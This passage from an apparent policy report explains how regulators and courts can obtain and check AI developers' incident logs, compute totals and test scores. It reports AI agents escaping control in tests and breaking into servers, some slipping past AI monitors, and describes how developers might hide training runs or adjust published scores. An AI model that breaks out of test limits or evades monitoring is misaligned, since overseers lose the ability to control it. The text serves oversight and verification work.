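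Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that a developer of general-purpose models must keep, plus any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither article lets officials search a developer's offices, so the Commission still depends on the developer to find the right transcripts.

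### The American subpoenas of 2026

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order to produce documents, gave OpenAI from 20 August to 14 September to answer 16 requests about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer protection laws, according to the Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

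Much of the drafting is good. Alabama defines the break-in using two published accounts as they stood on particular dates, so later edits cannot change the question. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when and why. It must list any search terms it used to find each file, which could reveal an incomplete search. It must also hand over relevant files it discovers later.

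Other parts of Alabama's demand suit emails better than AI records. The state asks for the unreleased model's "materials" and defines a document as a record of any kind, which, read literally, could include the model's weights. OpenAI would then have to deliver the weights to Montgomery on a disc or external hard drive. The state probably doesn't want them, and could have avoided a dispute by explicitly excluding them.

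Alabama also asks for a hash of each file, made with the MD5 function. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could create two different files with the same MD5 hash, so SHA-256 would be a better choice. A more serious problem is that OpenAI calculates the hash while preparing the files for the state, so the state cannot use it to detect earlier changes.

Whoever assembles the files must swear in an affidavit that the search was diligent and the answers are complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief". Anthropic's staff could honestly have sworn the same about the search that missed a fourth incident. The affidavit is still useful because it must name people who can testify about how OpenAI found the records.

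California followed with a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

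About seven weeks later, the state sued. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to share information. A judge could narrow this disagreement by asking OpenAI for an index of the records it holds and those it has delivered.

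The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state can learn little from the number alone, because it could refer to 80 break-ins or mostly to agents that opened a forbidden web page. To check it, the state needs OpenAI's definition of losing control, the list of incidents and the search that produced the list.

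Suing OpenAI lets California use court discovery to question witnesses under oath and ask the judge to compel answers. It also gives OpenAI the right to demand relevant material from the state.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Curi's *Scoop* (2026) describes the subject as consumer harms. That focus could limit what the agency can demand. OpenAI's statements to its customers about safety are plainly relevant, but the company might argue that a test harming another business is not. The FTC can use these demands to obtain documents, written answers and testimony, but a company can ask the agency to narrow them, and only a court can enforce them.

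Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law. It also reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless the company accepts third-party oversight, among other conditions. If he succeeds, an outsider could watch future tests instead of asking for the files afterwards.

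OpenAI was already dealing with a separate demand from a coalition of states. In June, New York's attorney general sent it a subpoena about advertising, users' health data, minors and its internal policies, according to an unnamed source cited by the Miami Herald. Overlapping demands are a burden, but a company that has indexed its records well can reuse much of the work.

### Why private claimants struggle

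An attorney general can investigate before making any accusation, but a private claimant usually has to persuade a judge that her claim is plausible before she gets discovery. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" because she needs the evidence to justify her request for it, and the developer need not hand it over until she has justified the request. They call the wider problem the privatization of proof, in which a private party controls the evidence and can demand that others justify access while withholding what they need to do so.

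In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a criminal case, a California court denied the defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. One reason was that published articles and patents described the method. But two programs can follow the same published method and still differ in details that affect the result.

A New Jersey court ordered disclosure of the TrueAllele code in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The defence could point to problems with FST, a similar program. Experts had been able to examine FST's code only because a federal judge ordered its disclosure in an earlier case. The code revealed an undocumented design choice that was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it. The order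 in *Pickett* was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

Another way to resist disclosure is to argue that the software didn't make the decision. Canada's immigration authorities described Chinook as a display tool, and the court found the officers' notes and a separate risk score irrelevant. Two Black homeowners accuse the insurer State Farm of discrimination, and the company says employees decided claims individually. If a court accepts that, the homeowners may be unable to sue on behalf of a larger group. UnitedHealth similarly says its nH Predict tool only guided doctors' decisions about elderly patients' care. The patients' case could proceed because the company had promised in its own policies that doctors would decide.

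Developers also object to the cost of producing evidence. In the New York Times case, OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the publishers could search its training data. After the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results on one machine were deleted. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the machine. The publishers responded by asking OpenAI for what it counted as nearly 500 million separate admissions. The search now uses web addresses and six-word sequences from each article, which OpenAI can look for on its own. It can still miss an article that another site has paraphrased.

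Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers have and claimants usually lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, compute and infrastructure (the software tools for working with models). Lawyers tend to fight over the first four, but the last three matter just as much, because a claimant who obtains a million transcripts can do very little with them without engineers to read them.

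They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a publisher may want to know whether a developer trained on its articles. If the developer refuses to open its data, the publisher could query several models of similar size instead. If models released before an article appeared cannot reproduce it and later ones can, their output probably came from the article rather than from lucky prediction.

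Testing the model directly works best for questions about how it behaves in general, and badly for questions about what a particular agent did on a given date. A claimant can run the same model a thousand times and learn that it often breaks into servers, but not which servers the agent entered in her case or when an employee saw the alert. For those facts she needs the logs or an independent record of the same events.

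### A three-part test for access, applied to a break-in

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use to settle such disputes. First, the judge asks whether the claimant can already prove her claim, and whether she could prove it with everything the developer has. The test continues only if the answers are no and yes. Second, the judge compares the request with a baseline, the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if:

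benefit of request ÷ risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline ÷ risk of baseline

Third, the developer can offer an alternative, which must be just as useful for proving the claim and must not lower the request's ratio of benefit to risk.

Suppose a company sues a developer for carelessness after the developer's agents break into its servers. Its own logs prove the break-in, but not that the developer ignored warnings. The developer's files could settle that, so the claim passes the first step. These scores for the other steps are invented:

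| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: transcripts of the agents that entered the servers, the test's network settings and the alerts it set off | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Request A: all transcripts from two years of hacking tests | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| Request B: the baseline plus staff messages about earlier warnings | 78 | 12 | 6.5 |
| Alternative 1: the same files as B, in a secure room with search tools | 78 | 8 | 9.75 |
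| Alternative 2: the developer's written summary | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Request A fails and Request B passes. The developer can insist on the secure room, because the company can prove as much there at less risk, but not on the summary. Although the summary has the highest ratio, it is less useful than the files because the defendant wrote it.

The result seems fair, but the test could go wrong in several ways. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to recreate the access. That makes some sense for a model or a dataset, which someone with enough money could rebuild. But nobody can recreate the transcript of a past run at any price, so the measure doesn't work for the records that matter most after an incident.

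The developer also knows far more than the judge about the risk of a leak, and gains by exaggerating it. A judge could have an independent expert estimate the risk, but the expert may need access to the developer's systems.

Deleting the logs might even help the developer. If the company could no longer prove its claim with everything the developer still has, the test would end at the first step, and judges would have to rely on the rules about lost evidence.

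A valuable request that carries slightly more risk can fail a ratio test. For example, a request with a benefit of 95 and a risk of 17 would fail with a ratio of 5.6, even if the extra files were decisive. A better rule might be to grant a request when the additional evidence is worth the additional risk.

The test also lets a developer accept an adverse inference instead of granting access. That might satisfy a company seeking compensation, but a regulator trying to prevent further break-ins would still not know how the first one happened.

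### What each form of access reveals

An outsider with query access can send prompts to a model and read its answers. She can learn how that version behaves today and repeat the test at little expense, but she cannot see what the model did in the past. She may also miss an ability that only unusual prompts bring out. If the developer has updated the model since an incident, she may be testing the wrong version.

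Raw logs show what happened, in what order and to whom, but they cannot show what the model would have done under other conditions. They also often contain other people's data. An outsider learns much less from a developer's selection of logs than from the full set, because the selection contains only what the developer found in its search and chose to include.

Access to model internals covers the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model calculates while processing a prompt. An expert can train a copy of the model further to find out whether it has a hidden ability, or look in the activations for signs that the model recognised a test. This work needs skilled people and a lot of compute. Access to the weights also creates a security risk, because anyone who stole a copy could run the model.

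A developer can provide logs or internals in an on-site reading room or a secure remote environment. A reading room makes copying difficult but slows the work. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 141,006 transcripts in Anthropic's first search would need nearly six years of full-time work, so reviewers need to be able to run search programs in the room. In a remote environment, they can run programs from their own offices while the developer controls what leaves the system. The New York Times dispute suggests that reviewers should also keep backups of their programs and results where the developer cannot delete them.

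*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, proposes three access levels. Evaluators at the lowest level can only query the model and get minimal information about it. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial information, and the highest gives full access to its internals and comprehensive information. The scale is a convenient shorthand in negotiations about testing, but it is less suitable for incidents because an investigator could have the highest level of access to a model and still lack the transcript of what it did.

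In *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that evaluation has to protect the outside evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. A developer that sees an evaluator's secret test questions could train its next model on them, and the scores would then mean little. Similarly, if an investigator searches the developer's machines for one employee's name, the developer may learn whom she suspects before she has interviewed him.

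Cryptography and special hardware may eventually let an evaluator run a private test on a private model, and they are already useful for testing some scores. A simpler method is often enough for an investigation. The developer loads the files onto a machine run by a neutral party and cannot see the investigators' searches.

### The developer's reasons for setting limits

| Reason | Why it matters | Reply |
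|---|---|---|
| Security | Each copy can be stolen, and a transcript of a successful attack can teach others to repeat it | Keep sensitive files in a secure room, and release dates, counts and redacted copies |
| Trade secrets | Rivals could learn how the developer trains its models | Limit access to independent experts bound by a court order or contract |
| User privacy | Conversations can contain medical details and passwords | Remove identities, use a random sample, or start with internal tests that involve no customers |
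| Cost | Searching huge archives takes engineers away from other work | Search a sample first, then share the cost of going further |

Security is the strongest reason for a developer to withhold records, particularly model weights and detailed attack methods, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of incidents or the dates staff discovered them.

Trade secrets deserve protection too, but developers tend to define them broadly. Cen and colleagues quote Meta as saying it withheld details of the training data for its Llama 2 model for competitive reasons. Authors suing Meta allege that this secrecy also helped the company avoid scrutiny of copying. Both could be true, so the motive for secrecy doesn't determine whether an independent expert should see the data.

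A developer that invokes its users' privacy may have used their conversations for its own purposes. Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI has historically trained models on users' prompts and the resulting outputs. This weakens any claim that only the user should ever have access to the chats, though it doesn't entitle a stranger to read them. In the New York Times case, the attempted compromise was a set of 20 million de-identified conversations.

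Judges have long dealt with objections to the cost of producing records. In an early decision in the *Zubulake* case, the court had a sample of old backup tapes restored to see whether they held useful emails. It then allowed a fuller search but made the claimant pay part of the cost. An AI developer could likewise search one week's transcripts before the parties argue about searching a whole year's.

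### Terms to settle in writing

An outsider who can negotiate access should agree on the details before opening the first file. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group, had to accept terms when they examined the Hugging Face break-in. At a minimum, the agreement should cover these points:

- **Scope.** Name the models, tests and types of record instead of asking for "everything relevant".
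- **Dates.** Include the months before the known incident, because an earlier one may have gone unnoticed, as at Anthropic.
- **Selection.** Let the outsider write the search or draw the sample, and see a list of what it left out. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on AI systems to monitor models in tests, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). A search limited to runs that triggered an alert would miss whatever those monitors missed.
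- **Time.** Start the clock when the files and tools work, not when the parties sign, and allow an extension if the developer delivers late.
- **Computing budget.** State how many processor-hours the outsider can use. A right to run tests is worth little if the budget covers only three attempts.
- **Reruns.** Require the developer to keep the model snapshot, prompts, tools and settings, and allow the outsider to change them one at a time.
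- **Redaction.** Have each deletion marked with a reason, and let a neutral person compare disputed passages with the original.
- **Publication.** Let the developer check a draft for secrets and factual errors within a fixed period, but not block unfavourable conclusions. The outsider should also be free to state which requests the developer refused.
- **Payment.** Set the fee in advance and make it independent of the findings. If the developer pays, the published report should say so.

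If there is little time to negotiate access, the most important terms to secure are the outsider's rights to choose which records to examine and to publish findings without the developer's permission. An outsider who sees only the records the developer selects may reach the wrong conclusion, and a developer that controls publication may block accurate findings.

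## Checking compute records

An outsider with a developer's scheduler logs can redo the compute arithmetic in minutes, but it is much harder to find out whether the logs cover every machine used to develop the model.

### Two ways to add up the compute

The hardware method, which the EngGPT2 team used, multiplies the chips' total running time by their peak speed and utilisation (the share of that speed the run achieved). Take an invented run on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

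10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about three times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk, and less than a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The second method starts from the model. It needs the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data):

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

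*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU, explains the factor of six. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 12.8 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the run above.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, counting them all would overstate the compute twentyfold. The formula also leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to each other in long texts, but this is usually minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from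 a detailed count.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the hardware method. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%, and the research group Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many machines. In the example, 20% would give 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 60% would give 4.6 × 10²⁵. Neither figure changes the legal position, because the run passes the EU threshold at any utilisation above 13% and would reach only 7.7 × 10²⁵ even at 100%. A regulator could therefore settle both questions without knowing the exact utilisation.

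That shortcut depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count operations equally at any precision. With 8-bit numbers, the chips could do at most about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the regulator could no longer rule out from the hours alone that California's threshold was crossed.

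A regulator should also check that "utilisation" means the share of peak speed. Common monitoring tools instead show the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. The regulator has few published figures for comparison. In one analysis, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models in its data.

### When the two totals disagree

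Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, even when everyone is honest. They suggest taking the harmonic mean, which leans towards the lower figure. If the methods give 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, above it. A regulator worried about under-reporting would do better to make the developer explain the gap.

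They also suggest treating an implausible gap, such as a factor of more than ten, as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that this would catch a careless developer but not one whose false figures are consistent. The developer in the example could say that it trained for 27 days on 3.8 trillion tokens. The two methods would then give 9.2 × 10²⁴ and 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which are nearly equal and just below the threshold. To expose the lie, the regulator needs evidence of what the chips did on the other 63 days.

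### What counts as training

A compute total also depends on which work is included, and this matters more than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now use much more compute for later phases, such as training a model to reason, and for generating synthetic data with other models.

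The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, but they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues propose narrower rules, which build on *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This table applies both sets of rules to an invented model, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

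| Work | Compute | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.8 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 1.7 | Counts | Leaves out |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Training a larger "teacher" model, whose answers the new model learned from | 20.0 | Leaves out | Leaves out |
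| **Total that counts** | | **10.5** | **8.8** |

The model exceeds the EU threshold by the Commission's rules but falls below it by the other set. The developer used 33.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, more than three times the total under either set of rules.

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. On a literal reading, the developer in the table could publish its synthetic data and bring its compute figure back down to 8.8 without making the model any less capable.

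The guidelines also accept an estimate that, in the developer's best judgment, is off by no more than 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Any report above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ therefore deserves a closer look. The Apertus team's 6.74 × 10²⁴ would stay below the threshold even with 30% added.

*California SB 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, according to a California State Assembly analysis. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year and to consider whether outside parties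 can verify which developers are covered.

Rules with many exclusions do badly by that test. A chip's usage log does not show why a job ran, so an outsider has to trust the developer's label. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques. Under the Commission's rules, a regulator should at least check whether any later job loaded the output of a supposedly failed experiment. If one did, the experiment may have contributed to the model.

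Downtime matters much less than missing phases. Hardware failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues put the resulting loss of utilisation at about 1%.

### Records that other companies hold

Electricity is a good place to look for the missing 63 days. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Over the full 90 days, the example uses:

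10,000 chips × 1.3 kW × 2,160 hours ≈ 28 million kWh, or 28 GWh

A 27-day run would use 8.4 GWh. If the meter shows 28 GWh, the developer has to explain the difference. The building's total electricity use will be higher still, because cooling also uses power. The developer must already estimate its energy use for the EU's technical documentation, so the regulator can compare that estimate with the utility's readings.

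| Record | Who holds it | What the example would leave | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity readings | Utility or data-centre operator | About 28 GWh, plus cooling | Training at other sites; whether the chips were training a model or serving customers |
| Cloud bills | Cloud provider | 21.6 million chip-hours | Work on the developer's own machines or with other providers |
| Chip sales | Chipmaker and resellers | At least 10,000 H100s | Rented, resold or smuggled chips; how much the owner used them |
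| Test scores | Anyone who can query the model | Abilities typical of a model this size | Better training methods, which produce the same scores with less compute |

The developer will most likely say that the chips spent the other 63 days answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the pattern of power use may help to distinguish training from such work. Since this is uncertain, a regulator should also ask for records of the customer traffic and revenue that 63 days of service would have produced.

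Cloud providers know a good deal about their customers' jobs because they bill for them. If a customer rented tens of thousands of closely linked chips for weeks, it probably trained a large model. But Erben and colleagues warn that these records give only an upper limit on the size of a run. The provider may also be part of the same company as the developer, which would make its bills hardly independent. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help to demand the records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for data to prove compliance. Under that scheme, a developer that used three providers could hide some of its computing by submitting records from only two.

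Sales records show who could have trained a large model. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. The 10,000 H100s in the example are capable of about 10¹⁹, so the order would not have covered them, even though at 40% utilisation they can pass the EU threshold in a month.

Test scores are the weakest of these checks. Models generally improve with more compute, so a surprisingly good score from a supposedly small run is a reason to ask questions. The score cannot prove that the developer lied, because the developer may have found a better method or trained the model on a stronger model's outputs.

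### Rerunning samples of the training

Outside records can show that a cluster was busy, but not that it did the training the developer described. To check that, a verifier can repeat some of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out a way to do this without repeating the whole run. Adapted to a regulator, it has four steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a model snapshot, the settings and a list of the data used since the last snapshot.
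2. It lodges hashes of these files with the verifier, as with the signed checkpoints of a log.
3. Once the hashes are in, the verifier picks segments of the run at random. A segment is the training between two snapshots.
4. The verifier loads the first snapshot of each chosen segment, repeats the training on the listed data and compares the result with the next snapshot.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

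1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a fraction f of the segments is false, each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a true segment, and the developer goes undetected only if every check does. With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With only 0.1% false, the same number of checks gives a 26% chance, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. These figures hold if the developer cannot predict which segments will be checked and a false segment always fails when the verifier reruns it.

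The amount of training a verifier must repeat for 300 checks depends on the length of a segment. With hourly snapshots, the 90-day run has 2,160 segments, so the verifier would repeat 14% of the training. With a snapshot every five minutes, it would repeat only 1.2%, which would take 25 hours on a cluster of the same size. But each snapshot of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The developer would have to store nearly 26,000 of them, or about 21 petabytes, plus the other data needed to restart training from them.

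The compute needed for checking also grows with the number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If all of them were the size of the example, checking 300 five-minute segments of each would take as much compute in total as one to four complete runs. A government could afford this, though the checks would need chips that developers also want.

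### Why an honest rerun does not match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets a total of 1,000.8, which it rounds up to 1,001. Thousands of chips working together may not add their results in the same order twice, and these tiny differences build up as training goes on.

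The verifier therefore accepts a rerun that comes close enough. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition:

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the first snapshot, xᵢ is the data, g is the training procedure and θᵢ₊₁ is the next snapshot that the developer saved. The function d measures how far θᵢ₊₁ is from the rerun's result, and ε is the tolerance. If ε is too small, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too large, false segments pass. A sensible verifier would set ε before looking at the disputed run, by rerunning some segments known to be genuine on several machines and seeing how much the results vary.

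Jia and colleagues designed their method to settle who owns a stolen model and to check work that a company outsources. In both cases, a cheat would claim to have done training that it hadn't. Jia and colleagues argued that forging the records would take at least as much work as real training. Other researchers have since shown that forged records can pass the original checks with less work, so passing them is useful evidence of training but not proof.

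A developer close to a legal threshold has the opposite motive, which is to hide training. Reruns can still help, because if the developer presents 90 days of training as 27, some segments will contain too little work to reproduce the next snapshot. The verifier also has to check where the run began. The first snapshot should contain fresh random numbers or be the last one from another documented run. Otherwise the developer may have left out earlier training.

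*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment. One checks for odd jumps in the model's error rate, and another measures how much the parameters changed between snapshots. The verifier can then rerun in full the segments that these tests flag as suspicious.

### Runs that nobody declared

All these checks sample only runs the developer declared. If it declares one run honestly and hides another, the verifier can rerun every segment of the declared run and find nothing wrong. Anthropic's first incident count had the same weakness.

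Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each chip save a hash of the model parameters in its memory at random times. Inspectors would pick chips at random, collect the hashes and require the owner to match each one to the records of a declared run. A hash that matched none of them would reveal an undeclared run. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

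The same formula gives the number of inspections needed. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a secret run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. On Shavit's assumptions, finishing a run of that size within 30 days would take about 3,800 of the chips, or 3.8%. If a chip saves a hash every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, so 63 inspections a month are enough.

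The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a hash from before a run passed the threshold is not evidence of a violation. If several owners each lent a few chips to the same run, inspectors would have to treat all the owners' chips as one stock and inspect many more chips.

Shavit calculated that if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 of them a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The estimate needs updating because the number of inspections grows with the stock of chips, and developers have bought many more since 2023. Even several times as many inspectors would cost little compared with the chips.

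A harder problem is that the same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to detect whether it is training a model, and so would exempt some chips from logging. The system could then show only that the monitored chips had been used within the rules.

### Can chips vouch for themselves?

Inspections would matter less if chips could produce reliable records of their own work. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the program it ran, is a step toward this. The H100 can already sign statements about its firmware (its built-in software) and security settings. These statements show that the chip started up with approved software, but not how much training it did.

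Shavit also doubts that attestation alone would stop a government, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks damage the chip, and an inspector can look for the damage. Attestation may therefore be enough for a company that fears a fine, but checking a rival state would also require physical inspections. A state may also suspect the chipmaker of hiding code in the firmware that bypasses the logging, particularly if the chipmaker is in the other country.

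### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The IAEA has long dealt with a similar problem in checking states' declarations of their nuclear material. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count and measure, and seals and cameras help to show that nobody moved anything between visits. If the two differ by more than measurement error can explain, the state has to account for the missing material.

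A regulator could draw up the same kind of balance for chip-hours. In the example, the cluster had 21.6 million of them. Suppose the developer accounts for them like this:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training (27 days) | 6.5 |
| Serving customers | 12.0 |
| Repairs and downtime | 1.1 |
| Unexplained | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **21.6** |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours could account for another 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Adding that to the declared 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take the model over the EU threshold, so the regulator cannot accept the claim until the developer explains those hours. The regulator also needs to check the 12 million hours of customer service, since they would be the easiest place to hide the rest of a 90-day run.

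The comparison has limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium years after a state declares it, but a chip keeps no trace of past work unless something recorded it. A trained model is also much easier to copy and move than uranium.

Before 1991, the agency's inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the material that the government had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme. In response, the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places in states that accept it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing another of the agency's practices, checking that a building matches its declared design. In a data centre, inspectors would look for hidden rooms with undeclared chips.

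### What exists and what is still a proposal

A regulator can already use both formulas, as well as electricity readings, cloud bills and sales records, at least where it has the legal power to demand them. Jia and colleagues have published working code for proof-of-learning, but nobody appears to have used it to check a frontier model for a regulator.

Rerunning a rival state's training is further off, since no developer would hand its data and model to a foreign government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing the reruns in a data centre that both sides trust. It rates logging parameters on individual chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for Shavit's full system was not yet available. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce an international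 agreement.

Developers may make a run harder to detect by spreading it over many small sites. Satellite images and power readings are best at finding large clusters, and even the 10,000 chips in the example draw only about 13 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects tracking chips through the supply chain and protecting whistleblowers to remain more effective, because neither depends on the size of the site. Both take time to set up, so governments that may one day want to verify an agreement would do well to start recording chip sales now. Otherwise, inspectors may later have to find the chips that were sold without a record.

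## Checking test results

Electricity meter readings can reveal a false compute total, but test scores have no comparable outside record. A score depends on choices that the developer made before, during and after the test. An outsider who doesn't know those choices can't repeat the test, and may call an honestly reported score false or accept a misleading one.

### What a score needs before anyone can check it

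To settle a claim based on a test, Zhao asks for the exact object tested, the version of the testing tool, a comparison with a trivial method on each data source, and a rerun with every version fixed. For a developer's score, the full list is longer:

| Detail | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the snapshot, and whether safety filters were on | The company may test one version and sell another |
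| Test | Version, and the items used | Publishers correct and replace questions |
| Prompts and tools | All instructions, and the code of the harness | A model that can run programs or keep notes solves more |
| Effort | Reasoning setting, and limits on time and tokens | Models often score higher when they can work for longer |
| Attempts | Tries per item, and how the developer chose the final answer | A model with a 60% chance per try succeeds 84% of the time if it gets two |
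| Scoring rule | Program, answer key, and treatment of cheating, refusals and crashes | Two honest scorers can mark the same answer differently |
| Raw outputs | Every answer, with its transcript | Nobody can rescore a bare percentage |
| All runs | Every run of the test, including discarded ones | The best of many runs is partly luck |

The last row is the hardest to verify because a developer can leave a run off the list. But each run uses processors, so the scheduler's log may reveal tests the developer didn't report.

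OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew the announcement and republished it the same afternoon with some different scores, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said it had made corrections to reflect the models customers can use, and that most tests have a few percentage points of noise.

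Outsiders can trace these changes because the Internet Archive had saved independent copies of the page. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that Astra's system card omits the number of items in the test, so outsiders can't judge whether 4.2% and 2% differ by more than chance. If the test had 500 items, errors would have fallen from 21 to 10, which could be chance, but if it had 5,000, they would have fallen from 210 to 100, which is almost certainly too large a drop to be chance.

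### Several correct scores for one model

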